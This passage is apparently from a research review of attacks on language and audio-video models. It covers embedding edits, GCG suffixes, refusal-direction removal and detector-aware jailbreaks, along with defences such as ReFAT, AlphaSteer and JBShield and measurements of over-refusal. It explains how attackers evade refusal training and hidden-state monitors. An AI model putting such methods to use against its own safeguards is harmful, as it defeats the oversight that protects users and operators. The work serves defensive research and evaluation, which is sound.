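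Each sound was trained on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday videos, then tested on AVQA, on short-answer questions about musical performances (Music-AVQA), and on descriptions of people at home (AVSD). The success rate is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

| Objective | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower hidden-state similarity | 15.1% | 10.3% | 41.5% |
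| Lower encoder similarity | 89.1% | 12.9% | 57.0% |
| Make the correct answer less likely | 10.3% | 10.7% | 50.4% |
| Reduce attention to video | 18.7% | 7.9% | 49.3% |
| Increase attention to audio | 56.2% | 9.8% | 43.9% |
| Randomise attention | 17.2% | 9.8% | 45.7% |
| All six together | 96.0% | 13.8% | 59.5% |

On AVQA, the hidden-state loss was one of the weakest, while the encoder loss did nearly as well as the full combination. The AVSD results are harder to interpret because every objective scored between 41% and 60%, including those that barely affected AVQA. A language model judged these descriptions and could fail one for a single wrong detail, so a small change might turn a pass into a fail. Testing ordinary noise of the same loudness would show how much of the 41.5% is due to the hidden-state loss.

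The added sounds were also loud. The researchers allowed changes of 0.3 to 1.0 on a waveform that runs from −1 to 1. The encoder attack had a signal-to-noise ratio of −1.8 decibels, which means the added sound had about 1.5 times the energy of the original audio, though the researchers describe this distortion as low. In the combined attack, the added sound had about four times the energy of the original. The hidden-state attack was quieter, adding sound with slightly less energy than the original, which may partly explain its weakness.

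### Why the hidden-state loss did poorly

The choice of layers made a large difference. When Hussain and colleagues applied the hidden-state loss only to layers 1 to 10, its success rate on AVQA was 32.9%, more than twice the rate for all 28 layers. Layers 11 to 18 gave 2.9% and layers 19 to 28 gave 2.6%. Optimising all layers together raised success only for the loss that increases attention to audio, though the paper states the claim without this restriction. Averaging the hidden-state loss over all layers gives the late ones as much weight as the early ones, so much of the optimisation may have gone into changes that hardly affected the answer.

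Success also depended on the training data. A sound trained on Music-AVQA with the hidden-state loss succeeded on 55.3% of that dataset's questions, compared with 89.1% for the encoder loss. The hidden-state sound succeeded on only 2.2% of AVQA questions, so it was not a general way of disrupting the model.

The ranking of the losses isn't firm either. In the main comparison, the loss on the correct answer succeeded 10.3% of the time after 300,000 training steps on 2,000 clips. In other runs it reached 87.0% and 93.2% with more steps, and 64.1% with only 200,000 steps on 1,000 clips. The researchers found that success was sensitive to the random starting point, so a single run could easily misrepresent a loss. The same caution applies to their test of perturbation size. The encoder loss succeeded 49.2% of the time at a limit of 0.3, 51.9% at 0.7 and 73.5% at 1.0, all below the 89.1% from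 the main comparison.

Still, work on images supports the encoder's advantage. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) lowered the cosine similarity between a vision encoder's clean and altered outputs, without using the question, the answer or the language model. They limited the change to each pixel to 2/255 or 4/255 of its range, far less than the audio attack allowed. Relative to clean images, captioning scores fell by 94.5% and accuracy on visual questions fell by 75.7%.

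They also prove that such a change reaches the language model when the projector between the two is linear. If $\Delta z$ is the change in the encoder's output, $W$ the projector and $\sigma_{\min}$ its smallest singular value (the least it can stretch any vector), then

$$\|\Delta z\,W\|\ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}\,\|\Delta z\|$$

As long as $\sigma_{\min}$ is positive, the projector can't cancel the change. The bound doesn't guarantee a different answer, because the language model's output might not depend on that change.

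The language model receives a sound or picture only through the encoder's output, so damage to that output affects all later processing. A text-only model has no separate encoder, and an attacker limited to real tokens can't alter their embeddings. The closest equivalent is probably the early layers, where the audio attack also worked best.

*LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) describes another image attack, which uses a hidden-state loss and four other losses. It learns two perturbations that can be added to any pictures, changing each pixel by at most 12/255. With all five losses, the attack caused wrong answers 75.8% of the time on average across seven models. No test used the hidden-state loss alone. Dropping it along with a loss that makes the attack independent of image order cut success on one dataset from 73.4% to 67.9%. Dropping the order loss with each of the other three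 losses instead gave 67.1%, 67.3% and 68.7%, so the hidden-state loss seems to contribute about as much as each of those three on that dataset.

### When movement changes the meaning

A text attack on a clean representation exists for image generators, which use a text encoder to turn a prompt into an embedding that guides the picture. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*, wanted a way to check whether an online service really runs the model it advertises. They used GCG to find a suffix $s$ that moves the embedding of the prompt $p$ away from its clean value:

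$$\min_s\ \cos\big(E(p\,\|\,s),\,E(p)\big)$$

Here $E$ is the text encoder. After each round, a vision-language model checked the generated image, and the search stopped once the image no longer showed what the original prompt described. The last suffix and the one before it lie on opposite sides of a boundary in meaning. The researchers then searched between the two embeddings for a point near the boundary and optimised a new suffix toward it.

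In a simpler experiment without suffixes, they located such boundaries by moving the embedding in a straight line from "a photo of a corgi dog" to "a photo of a bagel" and generating ten images at each step. Stable Diffusion 2.1 began to switch from corgis to bagels 35% of the way along and finished at 65%. Dreamlike Photoreal began at 60% and finished at 75%. The ranges for the other three models also differed. Within these ranges, the same embedding gave a corgi with one random seed and a bagel with another.

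The ends of each range are approximate because each step used ten images, but the pattern matters for any loss based on distance. The representation can move a long way with no visible effect, and then the meaning changes over a fairly short distance. A falling loss therefore doesn't show that an attack is about to work. The threshold also depends on the model, so an attacker can't reuse a distance that worked on another one.

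Jailbreakers have run into a similar threshold, and for them a change in meaning is a failure. In *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) weakened the part of dangerous words' embeddings that a classifier associated with toxicity. A small edit left the refusal in place, a moderate one removed it, and too large an edit made the model answer a different question. In one example, the edited embedding of "bomb" was close to that of "Bombay", and the model described a brand of gin. The researchers explain that the toxic part of the embedding also carries some of the word's meaning, so removing too much of it moves the word toward a neighbour.

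The edits also reduced the average accuracy of five models on ordinary questions, by 5.6 percentage points on TruthfulQA and 7.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Gemma 2's accuracy fell by 11.3 and 15.1 points, respectively. The attack changed only about 3% of the input tokens in these tests, so changing a few words can be enough to cause a wrong answer.

In *Embedding Poisoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked how Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies to ten harmful questions changed as they moved its token embeddings further from their clean values. They picked one coordinate at random, added the same amount to it in every token's embedding, and increased the amount in small steps. At amounts near zero, the model mostly refused. Larger amounts produced a mix of harmful replies and replies that stayed on topic but missed the point of the question. At the largest amounts, the model changed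 the subject or produced incoherent text.

The same regions appeared for all ten coordinates the researchers tried, whether they increased or decreased the coordinate. A large enough push in almost any direction may therefore cause drift. That would make drift an easier aim than refusal, which requires the right direction, for an attacker who can edit embeddings. The test was small, though, and these embeddings don't correspond to any text.

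### Departure measured at the output

An attacker can also define the clean behaviour by the model's output instead of its hidden states. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, looked for a short phrase that makes a model less useful on any task. They recorded the token $\hat y$ with which the model would most likely begin its answer to an instruction $u$, and measured how much an added phrase $z$ suppressed it:

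$$D(z;u)=\log P(\hat y\mid u)-\log P(\hat y\mid u\,\|\,z)$$

Like the clean-state loss, this score needs no correct answer and doesn't specify what the model should write instead, but it covers only the first token of the reply. That token may matter for the rest of the reply. *SECA* (2025), a study of attacks that cause hallucinations, reports a strong association between an incorrect first token and hallucinated reasoning in the explanation.

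Wu and colleagues trained a small language model on 14,824 unlabelled instructions to propose phrases. For each of four target models, they kept the phrase with the highest score on the instruction it was written for. They appended that same phrase to every question in nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Benchmark scores fell by 40.2 percentage points on average, and they fell in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

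In the same tests, GCG suffixes optimised for their usual objective lowered scores by 24.3 points, and hand-written distractions, such as instructions about length or format, lowered them by 12.1 points. Since the ordinary GCG suffixes can do more than half as much damage as suffixes optimised for drift, a study of drift needs to compare against them to show what its loss adds.

Three annotators then sorted 1,000 of the failures, 250 per model, by what had gone wrong:

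| Model | Average change in score | Most common failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −66.5 points | Very short reply | 88.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −45.9 points | Unusable format | 62.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −27.9 points | Long text unrelated to the task | 96.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −20.5 points | Well-formed wrong answer | 61.2% |

The same loss produced very different failures in the four cases. Only Llama mostly gave fluent answers with the wrong content, which is closest to semantic drift in the narrow sense. Mistral's replies no longer addressed the task at all, and Qwen's often contained little to interpret.

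Across the four models, a larger departure went with more damage. On its original instruction, Qwen's phrase lowered the log-probability of the preferred first token by 62.1, Gemma's by 45.8, Mistral's by 35.2 and Llama's by 33.4. Losses in benchmark scores followed the same order, but four phrases are too few to establish a rule. The match was looser among phrases for the same model. For Mistral and Gemma, the five highest-scoring phrases did more damage on average than the highest-scoring one. A large departure also doesn't have to ruin most answers. Llama's phrase made the preferred token more than ten billion times less likely, yet Llama lost only 20.5 points, perhaps because a model can begin differently and still reach the right answer.

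### Telling a changed meaning from a broken answer

Task accuracy is the easiest measure of drift, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. For example, Gemma's format failures may include correct answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Hussain and colleagues measure attack success only on questions that the model answered correctly before the attack. Ishmam and colleagues define success as an incorrect output, which would include mistakes the model already made without the attack unless they excluded those first.

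For open-ended answers, a researcher can use sentence embeddings to compare the altered reply with the clean one. This was unreliable in the retrieval attacks, where clear refusals could still resemble the original answers. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of detecting refusal and drift, using each to guide the same search for an edit of the right size. With sentence similarity, the search produced a successful jailbreak for 16.2% of requests. The rate was 36.0% with keyword rules, 66.1% with a small Llama model as judge, and 88.6% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o also decided which final answers counted as successes, so its lead partly reflects agreement with its own judgments. Sentence similarity probably is a weaker guide, though, because the search also reached 85.6% with DeepSeek-R1 as judge.

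Even a model judge can distinguish changed meaning from incoherence only if its question separates the two. Zhao, Li and colleagues asked their judge whether the image clearly and faithfully represented the original prompt, and allowed only yes or no. A clear picture of a bagel and a meaningless blur would both get a no. The AVSD judge has the same limitation, since it marks a description only as correct or incorrect.

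*Embedding Poisoning* uses categories that are more useful here: replies that keep the topic but miss the request, replies about another topic, and "glitch" replies that no reader could interpret. The first two are drift and the last is incoherence. Human annotators for Wu and colleagues made similar distinctions without seeing the model's name or the added phrase.

The model's own confidence can't replace such labels. After the combined audio attack on AVQA, VideoLLAMA2's average confidence was 0.85 in the wrong answers the attack caused, compared with 0.93 in clean answers. This suggests that the model wasn't simply uncertain, but a model can also be confident while repeating the same fragment. A more direct test would be to show people only the reply and ask what question it answers. The meaning has changed if they agree on a question other than the original, and the reply is incoherent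 if they can't name one. Comparing two clean replies to the same prompt would also show how much replies differ without any attack.

The altered input also needs checking. *SECA* requires an attacked prompt to keep its original meaning and to read coherently. Without the first requirement, a suffix could change the request, and a model that answered the new request would be working properly. This is a possible weakness of any attack that appends unrestricted text, including the suffixes for image generators and the phrases that lower benchmark scores. For example, a suffix that names another object could change the picture without any failure in the encoder.

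### Whether distance predicts the wrong answer

As the toy example with three coordinates showed, very different states can have the same cosine with the clean state. How much the loss leaves open depends on the angle $\varphi$ from the clean state, because any state can be written as

$$\frac{h}{\|h\|}=\cos\varphi\;\hat c+\sin\varphi\;u$$

where $\hat c$ is the clean direction and $u$ is a unit vector at right angles to it. The loss doesn't depend on $u$. The encoder attack in *SoundBreak* lowered similarity to 0.50 on VideoLLAMA2's own encoder, an angle of 60 degrees. At that angle, $\sin\varphi$ is about 0.87, so the part that the loss leaves open is larger than the part it controls.

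At 90 degrees, the direction depends entirely on $u$. Beyond that, $u$ matters less and less, and at 180 degrees it has no effect. An exactly negated state would therefore have a definite direction, and the model's response to it might be repeatable. But the encoder attack changed 89.1% of the correct answers after moving only a third of the way to exact negation, which is too far from the target for the target to determine the new answers.

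Under the combined audio attack, accuracy on AVQA fell from 95.6% to 3.9%, and with the encoder loss alone it fell to 11.0%. Random guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model must have favoured wrong options or given replies that matched no option. The accuracy figures don't show which. The combined attack includes a loss that penalises the correct answer, but the encoder loss doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

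Experiments with image generators show more clearly what happens after a model leaves its clean state. One prompt optimised for Stable Diffusion XL made that model produce apples, shoes and buildings with different random seeds. With the same prompt, some other models consistently produced apples, and others shoes or a woman. Past the boundary, a prompt's new meaning can therefore be stable within one model, but it may differ in another.

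Wu and colleagues found the same kind of regularity in text. They repeated their search with six proposal models, which gave 24 pairs of target model and phrase, and grouped the failed outputs by similarity. In 19 of the 24 pairs, at least 70% of the failures fell into one group. When they pooled the six phrases for each model, the largest group held only 20% to 49%. The kind of failure therefore depends on the phrase as well as the model, and an attacker can learn it by trying the phrase on a few questions. The groups describe the general form of the output, so they don't show that a particular question will get a particular wrong answer.

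An attacker who wants a specific wrong answer would do better to put that answer in the loss. If the attacker only wants a certain kind of failure, they could use distance from the clean state to propose candidates, then test which ones cause that failure, as with induced refusals.

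## Defences and how they were tested

Some defences change how a model uses its refusal direction, and others monitor hidden states for signs of an attack. Most of this work is about jailbreaks. The main experiments on the defences described here tested attacks meant to lower refusal of harmful requests, and none tested attacks meant to cause refusal of harmless ones. Most studies also counted how often the defended model refused harmless requests with no attacker involved, which measures over-refusal but not resistance to someone trying to increase it. By contrast, Shao and colleagues tested their noise-based countermeasures on images that an attacker had altered to cause refusals.

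### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Yu and colleagues first computed the average change in hidden state between harmful prompts and the versions that succeeded as jailbreaks, for four kinds of attack. In three models, these changes pointed largely against the refusal direction. They then reset each jailbreak's component along that direction to the average for the original harmful prompts, and most of the attacks stopped working. Removing the direction during training should therefore imitate many attacks without searching for any of them.

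Their method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), repeats these steps:

1. Every four training steps, it runs 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests through the current model and computes the refusal direction at each layer. The direction has to be recomputed because it moves as the weights change.
2. Half the time, it removes that direction from the hidden states of the harmful training requests, in roughly the last three quarters of the layers.
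3. It trains the model to refuse the harmful requests, with or without the edit.
4. It trains the model to answer harmless requests, always without the edit.

If $H$ stands for a request's hidden states and $R$ for the refusal directions at all layers, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\tfrac12\log P(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid x_{\text{harm}},H-R)-\tfrac12\log P(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid x_{\text{harm}},H)-\log P(y_{\text{help}}\mid x_{\text{safe}},H)$$

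The first term forces the model to recognise harmful requests without relying on its most obvious signal. After training, the model runs without any edit.

The researchers trained on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, plus 150 from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table compares ReFAT with ordinary refusal training on the same data. PAIR is an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request.

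| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Success when the direction is removed | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 96.4% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% | 88.4% |
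| ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-7B, original | 61.4% | 38.4% | 92.8% | 89.2% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 54.7% | 29.5% | 44.2% | 88.4% |
| ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 18.8% | 88.7% |

ReFAT made all three models much harder to jailbreak and caused no more over-refusal than ordinary refusal training. On 5,700 multiple-choice knowledge questions, the three ReFAT models refused eight in total. The XSTest result is somewhat biased in ReFAT's favour, though, because the training data included other requests from the same benchmark.

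ReFAT's advantage is clearest when the attacker removes the refusal direction, which is the attack it trains against. Against GCG on Llama-3-8B, two other forms of adversarial training did slightly better, holding the attack's success rate to 9.1% and 11.8%. But they needed about ten times as much computation, because they search for a damaging change at every step. The GCG suffixes that still worked against ReFAT often pushed the model into Italian or heavy slang. Yu and colleagues suggest that the refusal direction didn't cover such cases because their sample requests were all in standard English.

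### Varying how refusals begin

ReFAT leaves the wording of refusals alone, but *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* traces part of the problem to that wording. Consider the loss on the first token $r_i$ of the refusal for training example $i$. Its gradient with respect to the final-layer state is

$$g_i=-w_{r_i}+\sum_k p_k w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the output vector for token $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability that the model currently gives it. If every refusal starts with "I", every gradient contains the same term, $-w_{\text{I}}$. Training then pushes the states of all harmful prompts in much the same direction, which makes that direction easy to find and remove.

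The paper measures this concentration by stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. For the matrix that records each refusal's first token, it equals $1/f_{\max}$, where $f_{\max}$ is the share of refusals that use the most common opening. It is 1 if all refusals start the same way and 16 if they use 16 openings equally often. The later steps of training could reduce this difference, so the experiments checked whether it remains in the hidden states.

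In the main test, the researcher fine-tuned OLMo 2, a model with one billion parameters, on 40 chemistry prompts paired with refusals. The refusals began with between 1 and 16 different first tokens, depending on the run. For each run, the researcher kept the first version of the model that refused at least 60% of the prompts, then removed its refusal direction. When the first tokens were more varied, the refusal states had a higher stable rank, and removing the direction reduced refusals less.

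The test covers only one small model and an attacker who removes a single direction. The chemistry prompts were harmless, so each run trained the model to refuse harmless requests, and the experiment doesn't show how varied openings would affect over-refusal in a normal safety dataset. Varied openings might both hinder and help an attacker who wants refusals. A search for one stock phrase would have a less natural target, but Wollschläger and colleagues found that adding any of several directions can induce refusal, and spreading refusal out might create more such directions.

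### Repeated attacks on matched states

In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) tested defences against an attacker with access to the weights. The attacker computes a refusal direction, removes it, computes a new one on the edited model, and repeats this for up to 20 rounds.

Their own defence tries to shrink the refusal direction by adding a penalty on the distance between the average harmful and harmless states at each of the $L$ layers:

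$$\mathcal L_{\text{mean}}=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big\|\mu_{+}^{(\ell)}-\mu_{-}^{(\ell)}\big\|_1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. If the penalty reached zero, the refusal direction would vanish and the refusal mean would coincide with the harmless mean, leaving an attacker nothing to aim at. But the model also needs to tell the two kinds of request apart. The researchers therefore added distillation, which keeps the model's next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt close to those of the original model.

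The tests used Llama-3.2-1B with 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The last column gives the number of directions the attacker had to remove before the model's refusal rate on the harmful prompts fell clearly below 30%.

| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 7.8% | 4 |
| Example answers only | 98.6% | 6.2% | 5 |
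| Distillation | 97.8% | 3.6% | 5 |
| Mean matching | 92.6% | 13.8% | More than 20 |
| Mean matching and distillation | 95.2% | 3.6% | 11 |
| ReFAT, one pass through the data | 100% | 23.8% | 9 |
| ReFAT, three passes | 100% | 21.2% | 12 |

Mean matching with distillation looks like the best compromise, but its advantage depended on which layers the attacker could use. The first attacks excluded directions from the last fifth of the layers, following the procedure of Arditi and colleagues. When the attacker could use every layer, three directions were enough to defeat the matched model, while the original model still resisted after all 20 rounds. Matching had apparently moved the refusal information into the excluded layers. A linear classifier could still separate harmful from harmless prompts with 99% accuracy, so the information was not hidden. On a small Qwen model, matching reduced the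 number of directions needed from two to one.

Merchan and colleagues also got less favourable results with ReFAT than Yu and colleagues had. The method resisted every attack that optimised the removed directions by gradient descent, but it roughly tripled refusals of harmless prompts. Yu and colleagues had tested larger models, changed fewer parameters, and included XSTest examples in training, any of which could explain the difference. Merchan and colleagues ran each kind of training only once.

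In a separate comparison with identical data and training length, the ReFAT edit raised harmless refusals from 15.6% to 27.2%. Combining it with distillation reduced them to 1.6%, and the model still refused 77.6% of harmful prompts after the attacker removed one direction. The combination also lowered the MMLU score by 3.7 percentage points. Training without the refusal direction therefore need not cause over-refusal.

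### Steering harmful prompts and leaving harmless ones alone

A defender can also add a refusal vector while the model runs. Adding it to every prompt makes the model refuse harmless requests too, as the steering experiments showed. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with a matrix $\Delta$ that computes a different vector for each hidden state:

$$h'=h+\lambda\,\Delta h,\qquad \Delta h_{\text{safe}}\approx 0,\qquad \Delta h_{\text{harm}}\approx r$$

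Here $\lambda$ sets the strength. The matrix should map a harmless state to nearly zero and a harmful one to the full refusal vector $r$.

The first condition is called a null-space constraint. A vector is in the null space of a set of states if it is at right angles to all of them. The researchers collect the hidden states of many harmless prompts and find the directions in which those states have almost no component. They build a projection $P$ that keeps only those directions and write $\Delta=\tilde\Delta P$. The harmless states then produce almost no steering, whatever values $\tilde\Delta$ takes. The researchers use regularised least squares to find the $\tilde\Delta$ that brings the harmful states closest to $r$.

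For example, suppose that all harmless states have a third coordinate of 0, all harmful ones have a third coordinate of 2, and $r=(0,4,0)$. The projection keeps only the third coordinate, and fitting without regularisation gives

$$\Delta h=\tfrac{h_3}{2}\,r=(0,\,2h_3,\,0)$$

A harmless state $(10,-1,0)$ stays where it is, while a harmful state $(10,1,2)$ moves to $(10,5,2)$.

Sheng and colleagues tested seven standard jailbreak attacks on three models, with the following results:

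| Model | Jailbreaks refused | XSTest requests answered | Grade-school maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 48% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Refusal vector added to every prompt | 100% | 4.0% | 65% |
| AlphaSteer | 92% | 91.2% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 21% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Refusal vector added to every prompt | 100% | 71.6% | 1% |
| AlphaSteer | 97% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 25% | 82.0% | 79% |
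| Refusal vector added to every prompt | 99% | 6.0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 98% | 79.2% | 79% |

AlphaSteer kept most of the protection and nearly all of the usefulness. However, the constraint covers harmless prompts that resemble the ones used to build it, and an attacker's suffix can make a harmless prompt look quite different. In the example, if a suffix moves the harmless state to $(10,-1,1)$, the defence adds $(0,2,0)$ and so supplies half of the refusal vector. The attacker has pushed only along the coordinate that triggers the steering, not along the refusal direction.

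This weakness follows from the formula, but only experiments can show whether real text can exploit it. The defence could also steer the model away from refusal, because $\Delta$ is linear and a state with a third coordinate of −2 would receive $-r$.

### A detector and an attacker who knows it

JBShield looks for jailbreaks in a model's hidden states without changing its weights. It computes two scores, each at a single layer. The toxic score measures whether a prompt differs from harmless prompts in the way harmful ones do. The jailbreak score measures whether it differs from plain harmful prompts in the way known jailbreaks do. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores pass their thresholds. A companion method adds the toxic vector to the hidden states when it detects toxicity, and subtracts the jailbreak vector when it detects a jailbreak.

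Its developers reported that no GCG-based attack succeeded on Llama-3-8B, including one adapted to the defence. *Revisiting JBShield* repeated the test with an attacker who knows the detector's directions and thresholds. The first attack, Directional-GCG, ignores the detector and only tries to lower refusal. The paper prints its loss as

$$L=-\cos(r,h)$$

and defines $r$ as the harmful mean minus the harmless mean. With those definitions, minimising the loss would move the state toward refusal, although the text says that it moves the state away. The paper's measurements suggest that the experiments used the opposite direction. Under the stated definition, the average projections of harmful and harmless prompts must satisfy

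$$\langle\mu_{+},r\rangle-\langle\mu_{-},r\rangle=\|r\|^2>0$$

so harmful prompts should score higher. The paper reports positive cosines for harmless prompts and negative ones for harmful prompts, which fits a direction computed as harmless minus harmful. With $r$ as the refusal direction, the attack therefore minimises $+\cos(r,h)$. Taken literally, the printed loss describes an attack that causes refusals.

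The second kind of attack minimises the detector's scores instead of refusal. The third, JB-GCG, combines the refusal loss with the square of the toxic score. The table gives results for 100 harmful requests. An attack succeeds if the answer is unsafe and JBShield doesn't flag the prompt.

| What the search lowers | Suffixes found | Flagged as toxic | Flagged as a jailbreak | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
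| Refusal only (Directional-GCG) | 98 | 91 | 98 | 6 |
| Toxic score only | 94 | 0 | 94 | 47 |
| Refusal and toxic score (JB-GCG) | 88 | 0 | 88 | 47 |

JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are high, so an attacker needs to lower only one. The paper presents JB-GCG as the strongest attack, with a success rate of 53.4%, compared with 50.0% for an attack on the toxic score alone. But those rates count only the requests for which the search found a suffix. Each attack succeeded on 47 of all 100 requests, so the refusal term made no measurable improvement. JB-GCG also succeeded on 27 requests against the companion method.

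The paper then builds a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification. For each prompt, it measures the cosine between the hidden state and the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives a list of 15 numbers. It compares this list with the lists for ordinary harmless and ordinary harmful prompts, using Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if ordinary prompts rarely vary in that way. The detector flags a prompt that is far from both groups:

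$$M=\min\big(d_{\text{harmless}},\,d_{\text{harmful}}\big)>T$$

At a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, the detector caught all 164 JB-GCG prompts. Unlike JBShield, it needs no examples of jailbreaks. It was weaker than JBShield on some standard attacks, detecting 72% of AutoDAN prompts to JBShield's 97%, and 58% of PAIR prompts to JBShield's 77%.

An attacker who knew the new detector succeeded on only 7% of requests and needed 13 times as many search steps. The printed loss for this attack also raises doubts. To evade detection, it adds the term

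$$\frac{\lambda}{d_{\text{harmless}}^2+\epsilon}$$

A search can shrink this term by increasing the distance, which moves the prompt away from the harmless group and makes detection more likely. In a pilot test of five values of $\lambda$, the smallest worked best, as expected if the term was hindering the attack. If the code matches the formula, the 7% is weak evidence of what a well-designed attack could do.

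An attacker who wants refusals has an easier task against this detector, because the user is likely to get an answer only if the request still looks harmless. If a suffix moves a harmless request into the ordinary harmful group, the detector doesn't flag it, but the model will probably refuse. If the suffix moves the request away from both groups, the detector flags it, and a system that blocks flagged prompts will withhold the answer. When the exemplars are ordinary harmful prompts, the refusal mean lies at the centre of the harmful group, so moving a request toward that mean is a direct way to attempt to get it into that group.

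### Why the test needs harmless prompts

A test with only harmful prompts can't detect an induced refusal, because every refusal in it counts as a success for the defence. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, show how much such a test can miss. They studied encoded prompts, an old jailbreak method that disguises the text of a request. Their main encoding replaces some Latin letters with similar-looking Cyrillic ones and adds a sentence saying that the request is encoded.

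They sent 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless requests on matching topics to four models. They also tested the announcement before unencoded text. The table shows the share of requests that each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, plain | Harmless, announcement only | Harmless, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 10% | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | 11% | 12% | 33% |
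| Tülu-3-8B | 93% | 16% | 46% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 91% | 1% | 12% | 64% |

Llama refused nearly all encoded requests, harmful or harmless, while Qwen still answered two thirds of the harmless ones (last column). This contrast is missing from the first column, where the four models look similarly safe and Llama looks safest. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests the harm gap. On these requests, it was about zero in Llama and 55 percentage points in Qwen.

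The announcement alone raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%. The researchers weren't trying to cause refusals, but this is close to inducing them with one readable sentence and no optimisation. However, the judge also counted as refusals any replies that were irrelevant or only repeated the request. Two other annotators, given the same instruction, put an estimated 63% and 49% of the judge's refusals in that category, so the encoded figures are better read as shares of requests that got no useful answer.

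Testing only harmful prompts can also hide an improvement. Over the later stages of Tülu 3's training, refusals of encoded harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, while refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%. A benchmark of only harmful requests would have shown the small loss of safety but not the much larger gain in usefulness.

A defence needs tests on harmful and harmless requests, with and without an attacker. XSTest covers harmless requests without an attacker. To measure how well a defence resists induced refusal, researchers would also need to test harmless requests with optimised text added.

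### Whether resisting jailbreaks makes refusals easier to cause

There is a simple argument that jailbreak defences help an attacker who wants refusals. Suppose that a model refuses whenever some internal score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and that harmful and harmless requests typically score $s_H$ and $s_B$. A jailbreaker has to lower the score by $s_H-\tau$, and an attacker who wants refusals has to raise it by $\tau-s_B$. These distances add up to a constant:

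$$(s_H-\tau)+(\tau-s_B)=s_H-s_B$$

If a defender lowers the threshold, a jailbreaker has to move the score further, but an attacker who wants harmless requests refused has to move it less. The defender can make both attacks harder only by moving the scores of harmful and harmless requests further apart.

Several results fit this argument. Adding the refusal vector to every prompt stopped almost all jailbreaks but also most answers to harmless prompts. In the study by Merchan and colleagues, the model defended by mean matching without distillation withstood all 20 rounds of the attack but refused more harmless prompts from the start. Sheng and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with several methods, including CAST, which adds a refusal vector only when a prompt's hidden state resembles those of harmful prompts. With CAST, all three models scored zero on both mathematics benchmarks. Sheng and colleagues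 explain that CAST mistook the problems for malicious prompts, so text that merely looked unusual was enough to trigger it. Inserted text also triggered Llama Guard 3 more easily than the original Llama Guard, although the two classifiers differ in many other ways.

Other results show that a model can become harder to attack without refusing many more harmless prompts. AlphaSteer greatly reduced jailbreaks, while the share of XSTest prompts answered fell by less than three percentage points. ReFAT had similar results on models with seven or eight billion parameters. When Merchan and colleagues combined the ReFAT edit with distillation, the model became harder to attack and refused fewer harmless prompts. All three defences seem to have improved the separation between harmful and harmless prompts instead of simply lowering the threshold for refusal.

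However, over-refusal rates measure how many harmless requests a model already refuses, not how close the others are to being refused. A defended model could answer every harmless XSTest request and still refuse most of them after a small perturbation. The low over-refusal of AlphaSteer and ReFAT is therefore weak evidence about how easily an attack can induce refusal. A direct test would run the same search for induced refusals on harmless requests before and after adding the defence, with equal compute, and compare how often it succeeds.

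ReFAT suggests a possible remedy. It teaches a model to refuse harmful requests when the refusal direction is missing, but its loss has no term that teaches the model to answer harmless requests when the direction is present. A defender could add one:

$$-\log P(y_{\text{help}}\mid x_{\text{safe}},H+R)$$

The extra term would train the model against the edit that induces refusals in steering experiments. It would also make the refusal direction a less reliable signal, so the model would need other evidence of harm. If that evidence were weak, the term could make jailbreaks easier again.
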